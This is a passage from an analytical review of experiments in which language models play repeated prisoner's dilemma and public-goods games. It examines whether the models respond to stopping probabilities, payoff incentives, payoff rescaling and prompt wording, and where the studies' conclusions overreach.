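If the defector had cooperated throughout, it would have earned 3/(1 − δ), which equals (3 + 3δ)/(1 − δ²). The difference is (2 − 2δ)/(1 − δ²), or 2/(1 + δ), which is always positive. At w = 0.01 the defector gains about 1 point on a total of 300. At w = 0.5 it gains 1.33 points on a total of 6, or 22%. Claude's unchanged play therefore leaves it proportionally more open to exploitation as the game gets shorter, although its first move remains defensible. Gemini's answers at w = 0.5 are close to this defector's strategy. It usually opens with defection, never cooperates after exploiting its partner, and cooperates after mutual defection 6 times in 50.

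The tournaments also provide cooperation rates broken down by the outcome of the previous round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* interprets them as showing that Gemini 2.5 Flash grows harsher as the termination probability rises, while GPT-4o mini grows more forgiving. Two further tournaments can help check this interpretation because they kept the termination probability at 10% and changed only the mix of players. In one, the researchers returned a random player to the population in each phase. In the other, the agents were four copies each of Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy by Bayes' rule.

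| Model | Previous round | 10% | 25% | 75% | 10%, random player restored | 10%, mostly language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Its opponent exploited it | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% | 23.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | It exploited its opponent | 33.3% | 55.9% | no cases | 45.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its opponent exploited it | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | It exploited its opponent | 20.2% | 12.8% | 0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |

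The evidence that a shorter future makes GPT-4o mini more forgiving is weak, because each tournament ran once and changing the opponents alone shifts its cooperation rates a lot. After exploiting an opponent, it returns to cooperation 33% of the time when the termination probability is 10% and 56% of the time when it is 25%. But adding the random player back raises the rate from 33% to 45% with the termination probability unchanged. Its rate of cooperation after being exploited triples when it plays other language models, but barely changes across termination probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%.

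Pal and colleagues also object that a rate "after being exploited" averages over many different histories and doesn't describe a fixed rule, because the models in the tournaments saw up to 20 earlier moves. The rate groups a model whose opponent had just defected for the first time in ten rounds with one whose opponent had just defected for the fifth time in a row. The mix of histories also changes with the length of the game and with the opponents.

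The researchers also describe GPT-4o mini's play at 75% as a collapse into unconditional cooperation, which their own counts don't support. On the six occasions when it had another move after being exploited, it retaliated five times, about as often as in the longer games. Its overall cooperation rate rose to 95.7% because most games ended before it had anything to retaliate against.

### Rates over whole games

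When an experiment measures cooperation over all rounds, the measured rate can fall as the probability of another round, δ, rises, even if players keep the same strategies. For example, a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector cooperates in the first round and defects from then on. It makes one cooperative choice in a game of 1/(1 − δ) expected rounds, so its cooperation rate is 1 − δ, which is 75% at δ = 0.25, 50% at δ = 0.5 and 25% at δ = 0.75. In a population with many defectors, this effect can hide a real increase in the willingness to cooperate.

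The mix of strategies in the population can have a similar effect, as the 10% and 25% tournaments show. In the 25% tournament with the newer models, every strategy kept its two copies in all five phases. At 10%, the player that alternates between cooperating and defecting disappeared by the third phase and the random player by the fifth, while the cautious Bayesian program grew to seven copies. A retaliating model therefore met more unprovoked defection at 25%. Gemini's overall cooperation was 8 points lower at 25% than at 10%, but its cooperation was also 7 points higher when it played among other language models than in the standard 10% tournament. The difference in opponents could therefore account for most of the apparent response to the smaller step.

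*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* also relies on rates over all rounds. The researchers gave six models almost the same instructions as Dal Bó's students had received in 2005, down to the die roll after each round and the statement that the player is a UCLA undergraduate who will earn a dollar for every 200 points. The temperature was 1, and the models had to state a reason before choosing. In each session, 24 agents met different partners under all three values of δ, and a second session presented the values in reverse order. Cooperation over all models was 33.3% at δ = 0, 38.4% at δ = 0.5 and 37.8% at δ = 0.75. Individual models differed enormously:

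| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1% | 22.7% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.2% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the models respond to the possibility of another round but not to an increase in its probability. People playing with these payoffs did respond when the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, with cooperation increasing from 17% to 36%. Taken at face value, the results show the models doing the opposite of what theory recommends at both steps. Their cooperation rises between 0 and 0.5, even though this step crosses neither threshold and defecting remains the better choice. It does not rise between 0.5 and 0.75, which crosses both thresholds.

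The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already cooperated every time at δ = 0, so it could not cooperate more at higher values. The other five models cooperated on average 20%, 29% and 24% of the time at δ = 0, 0.5 and 0.75. All of them except Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more at 0.5 than at 0, then less at 0.75 than at 0.5. The drop at 0.75 could occur even if the models cooperated more in the first round, because longer games leave more rounds to retaliate against o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which almost always defect. First-round rates would show whether this happened, but the published rates combine all rounds.

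The sample was also small. Two sessions, with four agents per model playing four games each, give each model 32 first-round choices at each δ. At δ = 0 there are no later rounds, so DeepSeek-V3's 3.1% is one cooperative choice out of 32. The first half of the conclusion also needs qualifying, because part of the models' reaction to "a future" must be a reaction to something in the description. A game with δ = 0 has no future, yet the six models cooperated in a third of such games, twice as often as in games described as lasting exactly one round (the section on wording compares the two prompts).

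### GPT-4 and the mere mention of an ending

Akata and colleagues report in their discussion that GPT-4 did not adjust when the probability of another round changed. According to Pal and colleagues, the supplement to that paper shows that GPT-4 defected in every round whenever the prompt gave a probability that the game would end, even a very small one.

A player who expects the other to defect should always defect, but GPT-4 did not otherwise play as if it expected this. In the ordinary version of the game, with ten rounds announced in advance, it cooperated in all ten with a partner who always cooperated, and also with a copy of itself. It stopped cooperating for good only after the other player had defected. Yet it defected when the ending was uncertain, even though an uncertain ending gives a reason to cooperate and a known last round gives a reason to defect. Akata and colleagues suggest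 that it may lack a mechanism for backward induction and long-term planning, and that it falls back on defection when uncertain.

In Pal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did the opposite and opened with cooperation in all 200 calls that mentioned a stopping probability. They write that GPT-4o and the other advanced models they tested keep cooperating when the prompt mentions one. This claim is too broad, since in their own data Gemini opened with defection 40 times out of 50 at w = 0.5. GPT-4o did behave differently from its predecessor, and there are several possible reasons.

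One difference is the payoffs. The main experiment of Akata and colleagues uses T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0, which gives an equilibrium threshold of 0.4 and a risk-dominance threshold of 0.7. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 5 points, more than the 3 that mutual cooperation adds per round. If the supplementary games used the same values, cooperating at w = 0.1 was worthwhile for a player who put the chance of a grim-trigger partner above about 17%, compared with 6% in the game of Pal and colleagues. At w = 0.01, the figure is under 2% in both games. A difference this small cannot explain why one model always defects and the other always cooperates.

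The prompts are a more likely cause. GPT-4 played whole games, whereas GPT-4o answered one hypothetical question at a time and read of "several rounds" before any mention of an ending. The difference may also come from changes in training between the two models, which neither paper's prompts nor results describe. Running both models on both prompts would separate these explanations. Until then, any claim that GPT models in general defect when told of a stopping probability, or that they ignore it, rests on one model and one style of prompt.

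### A known last round

A game with a fixed number of rounds is a simpler test, because the best choice in the last round does not depend on δ or the partner. Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other and copies of themselves for ten rounds, with one game for each of the 15 pairings. They told the models in one version of the prompt that the interaction lasts 10 rounds, and in the other that it lasts at least 10 rounds. Each prompt included the number of the current round and a list of all earlier rounds.

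When the prompt said the game would last "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it specified exactly ten, four of the five models still did, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. The two prompts differ by only two words, so GPT-5's change in behavior is good evidence that it used the information about the ending.

None of the models defected before the last round, and Pal and colleagues write that none applies backward induction. But GPT-5's plan is the best one against a grim-trigger partner, and a player who understands backward induction might choose it if they doubt that their partner will reason the same way. GPT-5's partners cooperated through round nine, so defecting earlier would have lost it points against any partner that retaliated. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the newest model in any of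 the four studies, so their results do not cover models released in 2026. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is a reason not to assume that findings about older models apply to newer ones.

The 15 games provide less evidence about the four other models than their number suggests. The prompts call every partner "another agent", and when both players have cooperated in every round, the history looks the same whoever the partner is. Each of these models therefore answered the same last-round question about half a dozen times, mostly at temperature 0. The prompt also states that the reward is the total number of points but doesn't tell the model to maximise it, so a model that cooperates to the end gives up 2 points without disobeying an instruction.

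In experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 behaved like these four and did not change its play in the last round. Against a partner who always cooperated, it cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 8 points in each, although defecting in the last round would have earned it 10.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* also includes games of one, two and four announced rounds, with these cooperation rates:

| Model | One round | Two rounds | Four rounds |
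|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9% | 37.5% | 46.9% |
| o1 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.0% | 37.5% | 40.6% |

GPT-4o's cooperation rises by 25 points as the announced length increases, a larger change than at any step in δ, even though longer games leave more room for retaliation. People also cooperate more in longer games of known length, though their rates are lower. If GPT-4o's choices depend on future rounds here, they seem to depend on the expected number of rounds and not on whether the last one is known. Its cooperation rates also depend on the set-up. In single-round games, it cooperated 7 times out of 32 under these instructions and never in 50 calls under the shorter prompt of Pal and colleagues.

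The researchers report that o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, match the equilibrium in one-round games. The models also defect almost always in games of two and four rounds, as backward induction prescribes. But they defect just as consistently when a die roll decides whether the game ends and δ is 0.75, where a player willing to take the chance that its partner will cooperate has good reason to cooperate. The results therefore cannot show whether the models reasoned back from the last round or would have defected in any game with these payoffs.

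## Experiments that change the payoffs

The payoffs make up most of the rules in a prompt, whereas the stopping probability takes up one sentence. Researchers have changed the payoffs in two ways. Some experiments increase what a player gives up by cooperating or what others gain from it, which changes how good a choice cooperation is. Others multiply every payoff by the same factor, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. A player who wants only points should respond to the first kind of change but not the second.

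Rescaling also serves as a check on the experiments that change the incentive. Making cooperation less rewarding requires different numbers in the prompt, and a model might react to the numbers themselves. Rescaling changes the numbers but not the incentive, so the model's reaction to it gives some idea of how large such an effect can be.

### A rising cost of cooperation

Pal and colleagues ran eleven versions of their game in which R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, raising x from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. Whatever the partner does, cooperating costs a player exactly x points and gives the partner 10. The equilibrium threshold is that cost divided by that gain:

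δ* = (T − R)/(T − P) = x/(10 + x − x) = x/10.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma only when x is strictly between 0 and 10. At x = 0, a player loses nothing by cooperating. At x = 10, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give each player 10, so the players have nothing to gain from cooperating.

The prompt describes the interaction as lasting "several rounds" and gives no stopping probability. Theory predicts that cooperation falls as x rises, but not the value of x at which a model should switch from cooperating to defecting, because that depends on the expected number of rounds. The table shows this value for three readings of "several". The last column uses the risk-dominance threshold, which is 2x/(10 + x) for these payoffs.

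| Expected rounds | δ | Cooperating stops paying against grim trigger above | Cooperating stops paying against an even mix of grim trigger and constant defection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | x = 6.7 | x = 5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | x = 8 | x = 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | x = 9 | x = 8.2 |

All these switching points lie well inside the range of payoffs that Pal and colleagues covered. But their stopping probabilities went only as far as δ*, so the payoff experiment is the stronger test.

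Gemini 2.5 Pro changes most on its first move, where its cooperative answers fall from 50 out of 50 at x = 0 to 5 at x = 9. GPT-5 changes most clearly after exploiting its partner, where its count falls from 50 to 11, and at the highest costs it comes close to always defecting. These are also the two models that adapted to the stopping probability, GPT-5 again after exploiting its partner, so both responded to two different incentives.

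GPT-4o's response is easier to miss because it would not show up in first moves or in games between two copies of the model. GPT-4o plays win-stay lose-shift when the cost is low and grim trigger when it is high. This switch is sensible. A constant defector exploits win-stay lose-shift in every other round, as it does Forgiver, and so averages 5 + x points, which is more than the 10 points from mutual cooperation once x exceeds 5. Against grim trigger, the defector earns 10 + x only once. Pal and colleagues calculate that, with few exceptions, the models' strategies are cooperative equilibria only up to x = 5, whereas GPT-4o's remains one at most values of x.

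The payoffs affect Claude Sonnet 4's play, but only at the extreme, though Pal and colleagues write that the model seems to ignore changes in the incentives to cooperate. It plays Forgiver at every x below 10. At x = 9, a constant defector would average 14 points a round against it, while Claude would average 4.5, half of what it could get by defecting too. At x = 10, where mutual cooperation no longer earns more points than mutual defection, Claude switches to tit-for-tat and so stops offering cooperation after mutual defection.

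Claude's first move stays cooperative even at x = 10. Below x = 10, an unchanged first move could make sense if Claude expects a very long game. At x = 10, the threshold δ* is 1, so no expected length is long enough to justify cooperating against grim trigger. The prompt does not tell Claude to maximise its points, and Claude may be pursuing something else. For a player who wants points, though, cooperating at x = 10 is a mistake, and the unchanged first move is stronger evidence of insensitivity than the identical counts across stopping probabilities.

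Llama 3.3 cooperates unconditionally when it gives up no payoff by doing so. As x, the payoff it gives up by cooperating, rises, its cooperation after being exploited falls and recovers several times, or at least does not fall steadily. Giving up more payoff is no reason to cooperate more, so part of this movement must be a reaction to something else, perhaps to particular numbers. At temperature 0, when two letters are almost equally probable, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change most of the 50 answers.

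### A larger gain for the others

The incentive also changes if the benefit to other players grows while the amount a player gives up stays the same. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* does something close to this with a public goods game played by three copies of the same model. In each of ten rounds, every player either keeps 10 points or contributes them to a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by a factor r and divide it equally among all three players, including any who contributed nothing.

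A player who contributes 10 points gets back 10r/3. With r = 1.1, the contributor gets back 3.67 points and so loses 6.33, while the other two players gain 7.33 between them. The contributor's loss falls to 3.33 at r = 2.0 and 0.33 at r = 2.9, while the others' combined gain rises to 13.33 and 19.33 respectively. Keeping the points is still the dominant choice in a single round, because r is below 3 in all three cases.

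Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o all contributed more as r increased, in both English and Vietnamese. Each curve averages only six to ten runs, so the gap between any two curves is uncertain, but their consistent order is better evidence. If r had no effect, the three averages for one model in one language would fall in the predicted order one time in six, and this would happen for all six combinations of model and language about once in 47,000.

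The paper calls this result consistent with game theory, but that is only loosely true. The prompts specify that the game lasts ten rounds, so players who reason backward from the last round should contribute nothing at any r. The models behave more like players who give some weight to the group's payoff and contribute more readily when they lose less by it. Agents told to be selfish contributed about 2% of the time or less, so nearly all of the response must come from agents told to be cooperative. The prompts also included worked examples of the payoffs, so the models did not have to do the arithmetic themselves.

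Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) used a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, where X ran from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. In their theory of how models use this information, a player who decides to cooperate expects the other to do the same with probability X. Cooperating means giving up 1 point and gaining 2 if the other player also cooperates, so it raises the player's expected score when X is above 50%.

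They then added 3 or 7 points to what each player receives when the other cooperates. The cost stays at 1 and the gain rises to 5 or 9, so the switching point falls to 20% or about 11%. Five models played these variations, with ten samples per decision. Under the original payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. With the larger gains, they first came close to full cooperation somewhere between 10% and 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also began cooperating at lower similarity, but still cooperated less when similarity was very high.

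GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level and with all of these payoffs. This is weak evidence that it ignores payoffs, because in a single round, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, and increasing the gain from the other agent's cooperation does not change that. The other models responded because they treated their own choice as evidence about the other agent's. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, and GPT's written reasoning tends to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker. A repeated game would better test whether it responds to payoffs, because cooperating can then raise a model's total payoff even if it doesn't treat its choice as evidence about the other agent's.

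### The same game in different units

When researchers multiply all payoffs by a factor λ, theory predicts a stable cooperation rate, so a change in the rate, rather than a null result, departs from theory.

In the similarity experiment, Kundu and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by 3 and by 10 and saw no qualitative effect on any of the five models. But they took only ten samples per decision, so the standard error reaches about 16 percentage points at similarity levels where a model's answers are mixed, and a sizeable shift there could have gone undetected. Still, rescaling mattered much less in this experiment than changing the gain from cooperation, which moved the switching point of three models by several steps with the same number of samples.

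*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 and 10, using the same three models as in its public goods game and 40 ten-round games per setting. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. The paper also reports that the smallest scale raised penalties across all models, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral defecting least at that scale.

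*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment by some of the same researchers, with firmer numbers. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself, with the length announced. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and asks the players to keep their penalties low. Two defectors get penalties of 6 each and two cooperators 2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator 10. The researchers used ten values of λ from 0.01 to 1000, five languages, and a line telling each player that it was cooperative or selfish. Each model played 200 games at each scale. The table shows cooperation rates at six of the scales, and the range between the highest and lowest rates over all ten.

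| Model | λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | Range in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% | 8.1 (6.2–13.5) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 24.3 (20.0–29.0) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% | 19.0 (16.5–24.0) |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% | 9.5 (6.8–15.8) |
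| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% | 63.6 (58.8–68.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% | 65% | 64% | 60% | 58% | 58% | 7.2 (6.0–13.3) |

The highest of ten noisy rates always exceeds the lowest, even if scale has no effect, so an interval for the difference that excludes zero does not show an effect. Han and colleagues therefore shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and compared the resulting ranges with the real one. For five of the six models, no shuffled range was as large as the real one, and for Claude the p-value was 0.0025. All six models depart from the prediction, but by very different amounts. Judging by the intervals around Claude's ten rates, chance alone could produce a range of up to about 5 points, so its true response to scale may be only a few points.

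The larger responses already appear in the first round, when a model has seen only the instructions and the penalties, so earlier play cannot explain them. First-round cooperation varied across payoff scales by 76 percentage points for Grok, 37 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 31 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Claude's first-round cooperation varied by 18 points, twice as much as in later rounds, so its cooperation rate over whole games understates how much it responds.

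The models also move in different directions. Averaging the first five models into one curve reduces the range to 15 points, compared with 25 for the typical model. A study that reports only a pooled rate can therefore show little or no response even when every model responded.

These results do not contradict the null result of Kundu and colleagues, who only scaled payoffs upward from whole numbers. In the larger experiment, much of the change occurs at or below λ = 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both, cooperated 45% of the time at λ = 1 and 44% at λ = 10. Grok was not among the five models whose payoffs Kundu and colleagues rescaled.

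At small scales, some models may have misread the penalties as rewards. The four numbers form a prisoner's dilemma either way, but the two options swap roles. If the numbers are rewards, the option that the researchers count as cooperation becomes the dominant, selfish choice, since it brings 10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0, depending on the other player's choice. In the earlier scaling experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese at λ = 0.1.

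The effects of telling models to be cooperative or selfish fit this explanation. At λ = 0.01 and 0.1, the first five models in the table "cooperated" more when told to be selfish, Claude by 22 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by 46. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini "cooperated" less when told to be selfish, by 21 and 22 points. Qwen and Grok "cooperated" more under the selfish instruction at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that these two may have taken cooperation to mean helping the interrogators, but leave the cause open. On either reading, the cooperation rate partly measures how a model interpreted the story.

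### Do people ignore the scale?

Reacting to scale is an error only for a player that cares only about the stated payoff. As Han and colleagues point out, a player may also care about things that do not grow with λ. Suppose it values loyalty to its partner as much as avoiding a penalty of 3. Defecting saves between 2λ and 4λ in a round. At λ = 0.1 that is at most 0.4, so the player cooperates, and at λ = 10 it is at least 20, so the player defects. Its cooperation falls as the stakes rise, even though its preferences are consistent.

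People sometimes respond to higher stakes, and a model that learned from human writing might have picked up something similar. In the human experiments that Han and colleagues review, raising the stakes has little effect on contributions to public goods, but people dividing a sum give away a slightly smaller share, and those who can reject an offer reject fewer when the amounts are very large. However, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant effect of payoff scale in their pooled data on repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

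This objection explains only part of the model results. Between the smallest and largest scales, cooperation drops by about 6 points for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as it would for a player with fixed scruples. But it rises by 21 points for GPT-5.4 Nano and 59 for Grok. In people, the effects of scale are mostly modest and appear when the sums are large relative to income. Grok's cooperation changes most between penalties of a few hundredths of a unit and penalties of a few units, even though nobody actually pays them.

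Random error in choosing could also explain a response to payoff scale. If a player picks the better option more reliably when more is at stake, its play should be most erratic at the smallest scale. Han and colleagues counted how many of a player's ten moves departed from the closest of four standard strategies. Only Grok's play became more regular between the smallest scale and the largest. The average number of departures rose from 0.3 to 1.1 for Qwen and from 0.5 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

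Grok's cooperation rates at the top of the range are difficult to explain by the size of the stakes. It cooperated 88% of the time at λ = 10, 65% at λ = 100 and 87% at λ = 1000, and the interval at λ = 100 does not overlap either of the others. A taste for fairness, a learned human habit or greater care at high stakes should each push behaviour in one direction as λ grows. The way the numbers were written is a more likely cause, although adding a decimal place hardly changed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's play in a small control.

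Reactions of this size limit what experiments with changed incentives can show. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round cooperation fell by 90 points as the cost rose, while rescaling moved Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's first moves by 37 points. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, but a reaction to the new numbers alone probably doesn't explain the whole fall. For a model like Grok, even a 60-point change after a new payoff table could be just a reaction to the numbers. To rule that out, the same experiment would also have to rescale the old table.

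## Responding to the number or to the wording

A researcher has to change the text of a prompt to change an incentive in it. The model may then react to the new incentive or to the new words, and the researcher can't tell which from its choices alone. Rescaling the payoffs helps to separate the two. For the length of a game, a researcher can describe the same game in two ways, or add a sentence and then change only its number. Two of the experiments already described include comparisons of this kind.

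### One game in two descriptions

A game with δ = 0 ends after its first round, and so does a game with an announced length of one round. Dal Bó's students cooperated about equally often in both, but the six models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* did not. Their pooled cooperation rate was 33.3% at δ = 0 and 16.2% with one announced round. Each model made 32 choices under each description, so the published rates convert into these counts of cooperative choices:

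| Model | δ = 0 | One announced round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 4 |
| o1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 64 of 192 | 31 of 192 |

The two Claude models account for 32 of the 33 additional cooperative choices, so the pooled gap is a finding about Anthropic's models. The other four models cooperated 12 times under one description and 11 times under the other.

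The researchers attribute it to "future-oriented phrasing". In their printed example, for δ = 0.75, a four-sided die decides after each round whether the same pair interacts again, and the text repeats several times that the players will interact until a 4 appears. If the version for δ = 0 kept most of this language, it described future interactions that its rules excluded.

Wording may not be the only difference, though. The games with δ = 0 were played in the same sessions as games with δ = 0.5 and 0.75, and the one-round games in the same sessions as games of two and four announced rounds. In half of the sessions, the one-round part came last. If the earlier parts were still in the conversation, some of the cooperation at δ = 0 may have carried over from the longer games. This is a serious possibility, because order had a large effect on Dal Bó's students. Separate cooperation rates for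 the two session orders would help settle the question.

Whatever its cause, the gap changes what the experiment implies about incentives. At δ = 0.5, the possibility of a second round raised cooperation to 38.4%. That is an increase of 5 percentage points over the games with δ = 0, but 22 points over the games with one announced round, even though those two baselines offer exactly the same incentive. The description can also create a null result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation was already at its maximum at δ = 0, so it could not rise from there, but with one announced round it cooperated in only 12 choices out of 32.

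Pal and colleagues' data on Llama 3.3 include the other kind of comparison. Their basic prompt mentions "several rounds" but no stopping probability, and with it Llama returned to cooperation after exploiting its partner in 49 of 50 calls. When they added a sentence saying that the interaction ends after each round with probability 0.01, Llama did so in 0 of 50. The count was still 0 when they raised the probability in that sentence to 0.5.

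It is hard to explain the drop from 49 to 0 by the incentive. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and is therefore about to retaliate. Cooperating now costs the player 1 point, because it earns 0 instead of 1, and restores mutual cooperation, which brings 3 points instead of 1 in every later round. Returning to cooperation is worthwhile if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3.

"Several rounds", w = 0.01 and w = 0.5 all satisfy this condition. If the partner plays grim trigger instead, the player should defect in all three cases. The right choice depends on what the player believes about its partner, and the added sentence contains nothing about the partner. A stopping probability of 0.01 implies about 100 rounds, which is more than most readers would take "several" to mean, so the sentence should, if anything, have made repairing the relationship more attractive.

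Llama's unchanged count between w = 0.01 and w = 0.5 is also weak evidence that it ignores the stopping probability. The added sentence had already pushed cooperation to zero, so a higher stopping probability could not reduce it further. At temperature 0, that drop may reflect only a modest shift in Llama's underlying probabilities, but someone who saw only the prompts with a stopping probability would conclude that Llama never cooperates after exploiting the other player and ignores the future.

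### How much harmless changes can do

These comparisons are by-products of other experiments. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, set out to measure how much a prompt's presentation matters when the game stays the same. They used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten announced rounds, and ran each condition 30 times. Every player received a short persona, a description of the character to adopt, with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as ordinary prose, as a bulleted list and as a table.

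When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted list, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3). The stopping probability's largest effect on any model's first move was about the same size, a 78-point fall for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table below gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced between any two versions. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

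| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2* | 77.7* | 36.0* | 7.7* |
| Description of the game | 19.3* | 3.3* | 9.0 | 8.8* |
| Presentation of earlier rounds | 6.2* | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The versions differ in more than layout. The prose persona mentions competitiveness in a subordinate phrase at the end of a sentence, while the list has "Stay strategic and competitive" as a separate command, so some of the effect may come from emphasis. One of the three descriptions of the game is also misleading about the incentives. It calls cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", but defection always earns at least 1 point, while cooperation can earn 0.

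The effect of wording also depends on the opponent. Against four fixed programs (tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector), switching from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, a little over a third of the effect between two copies. When two copies receive the same list, one defection can provoke another, so a small initial difference can grow over the game. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude and Gemini, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek. Responses to incentives can grow in the same way, so first moves allow a fairer comparison between the effects of wording and incentives.

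*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* found that sensitivity to wording also differs sharply between models in a bluffing game. Each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high, and the opponent can challenge the claim. Two models played ten games against themselves under each of three descriptions of the same rules. With a private number of 3 or less, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 59%, 59% and 58% of the time. GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, which was written as a story about claims and challenges, and 67% and 65% under two plainer ones. This difference could be due to the word "bluff", which only the original used, with a worked example, or to the range of permitted claims, which only the plainer ones showed again each round.

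So a researcher cannot assume that a wording effect measured on one model carries over to another. Nor can they simply subtract a large wording effect from a response to δ. If GPT-5.2 cooperated less at a lower δ under both the prose and the list, the fall within each version would still be evidence of a response, however much cooperation differed between the two. Wording becomes a problem when it changes together with δ, or when a researcher tests only one wording and draws a conclusion about the model.

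### Numbers are also text

Changing only the number in a fixed sentence is the cleanest available design, but the number is also text. A language model receives "0.02" and "20" as different tokens, which probably appeared in different contexts in its training data. Han and colleagues list the representation of numbers as a possible cause of the scale effects in the previous section, along with differences in the companies' later training and the fixed scruples and learned human habits already discussed. Their main experiment cannot separate these causes, because the smallest penalties are also the ones with decimal points. The penalties are 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1 at a factor of 0.01, and 0, 20, 60 and 100 at a factor of 10.

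A control can separate the effect of a penalty's size from that of its notation by writing the same penalty with an extra decimal place, such as 2.0 instead of 2. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite hardly reacted to such a change, which is evidence against a decimal point alone affecting that model's behavior, though small quantities might. Decimal points also can't explain the dip in Grok 4.20's cooperation at a factor of 100, because all the penalties at that factor are whole numbers.

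Han and colleagues suggest adding a condition in which the prompt gives no numbers and only ranks the four outcomes from best to worst. If a model played this version the same way as one of the numerical versions, that would show which numbers do not change its behaviour. But the ranking alone does not determine the equilibrium threshold, so this condition can check the effect of notation but cannot test the response to δ.

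A similar control is easy to write for the stopping probability w, because "probability 0.25", "a 25% chance", "one chance in four" and a four-sided die all describe the same value. If cooperation differs as much between these descriptions as it does between w = 0.25 and w = 0.5, the difference between the two values of w is weak evidence of a response to the incentive. None of the experiments on δ in the earlier section included such a control.

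### A test against irrelevant rewordings

An ordinary significance test asks whether two prompts lead to different answer probabilities. With enough calls, the answer is almost always yes. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, give an example in which they asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, once with full stops after his initials and once without. From 168,700 answers to each version, they estimated the probability of "yes" at 0.948 and 0.870. The p-value was practically zero, though hardly any reader would think the two questions different. (The caption of their figure gives the second question as whether he was "a great man", so the full stops may not be the only difference.)

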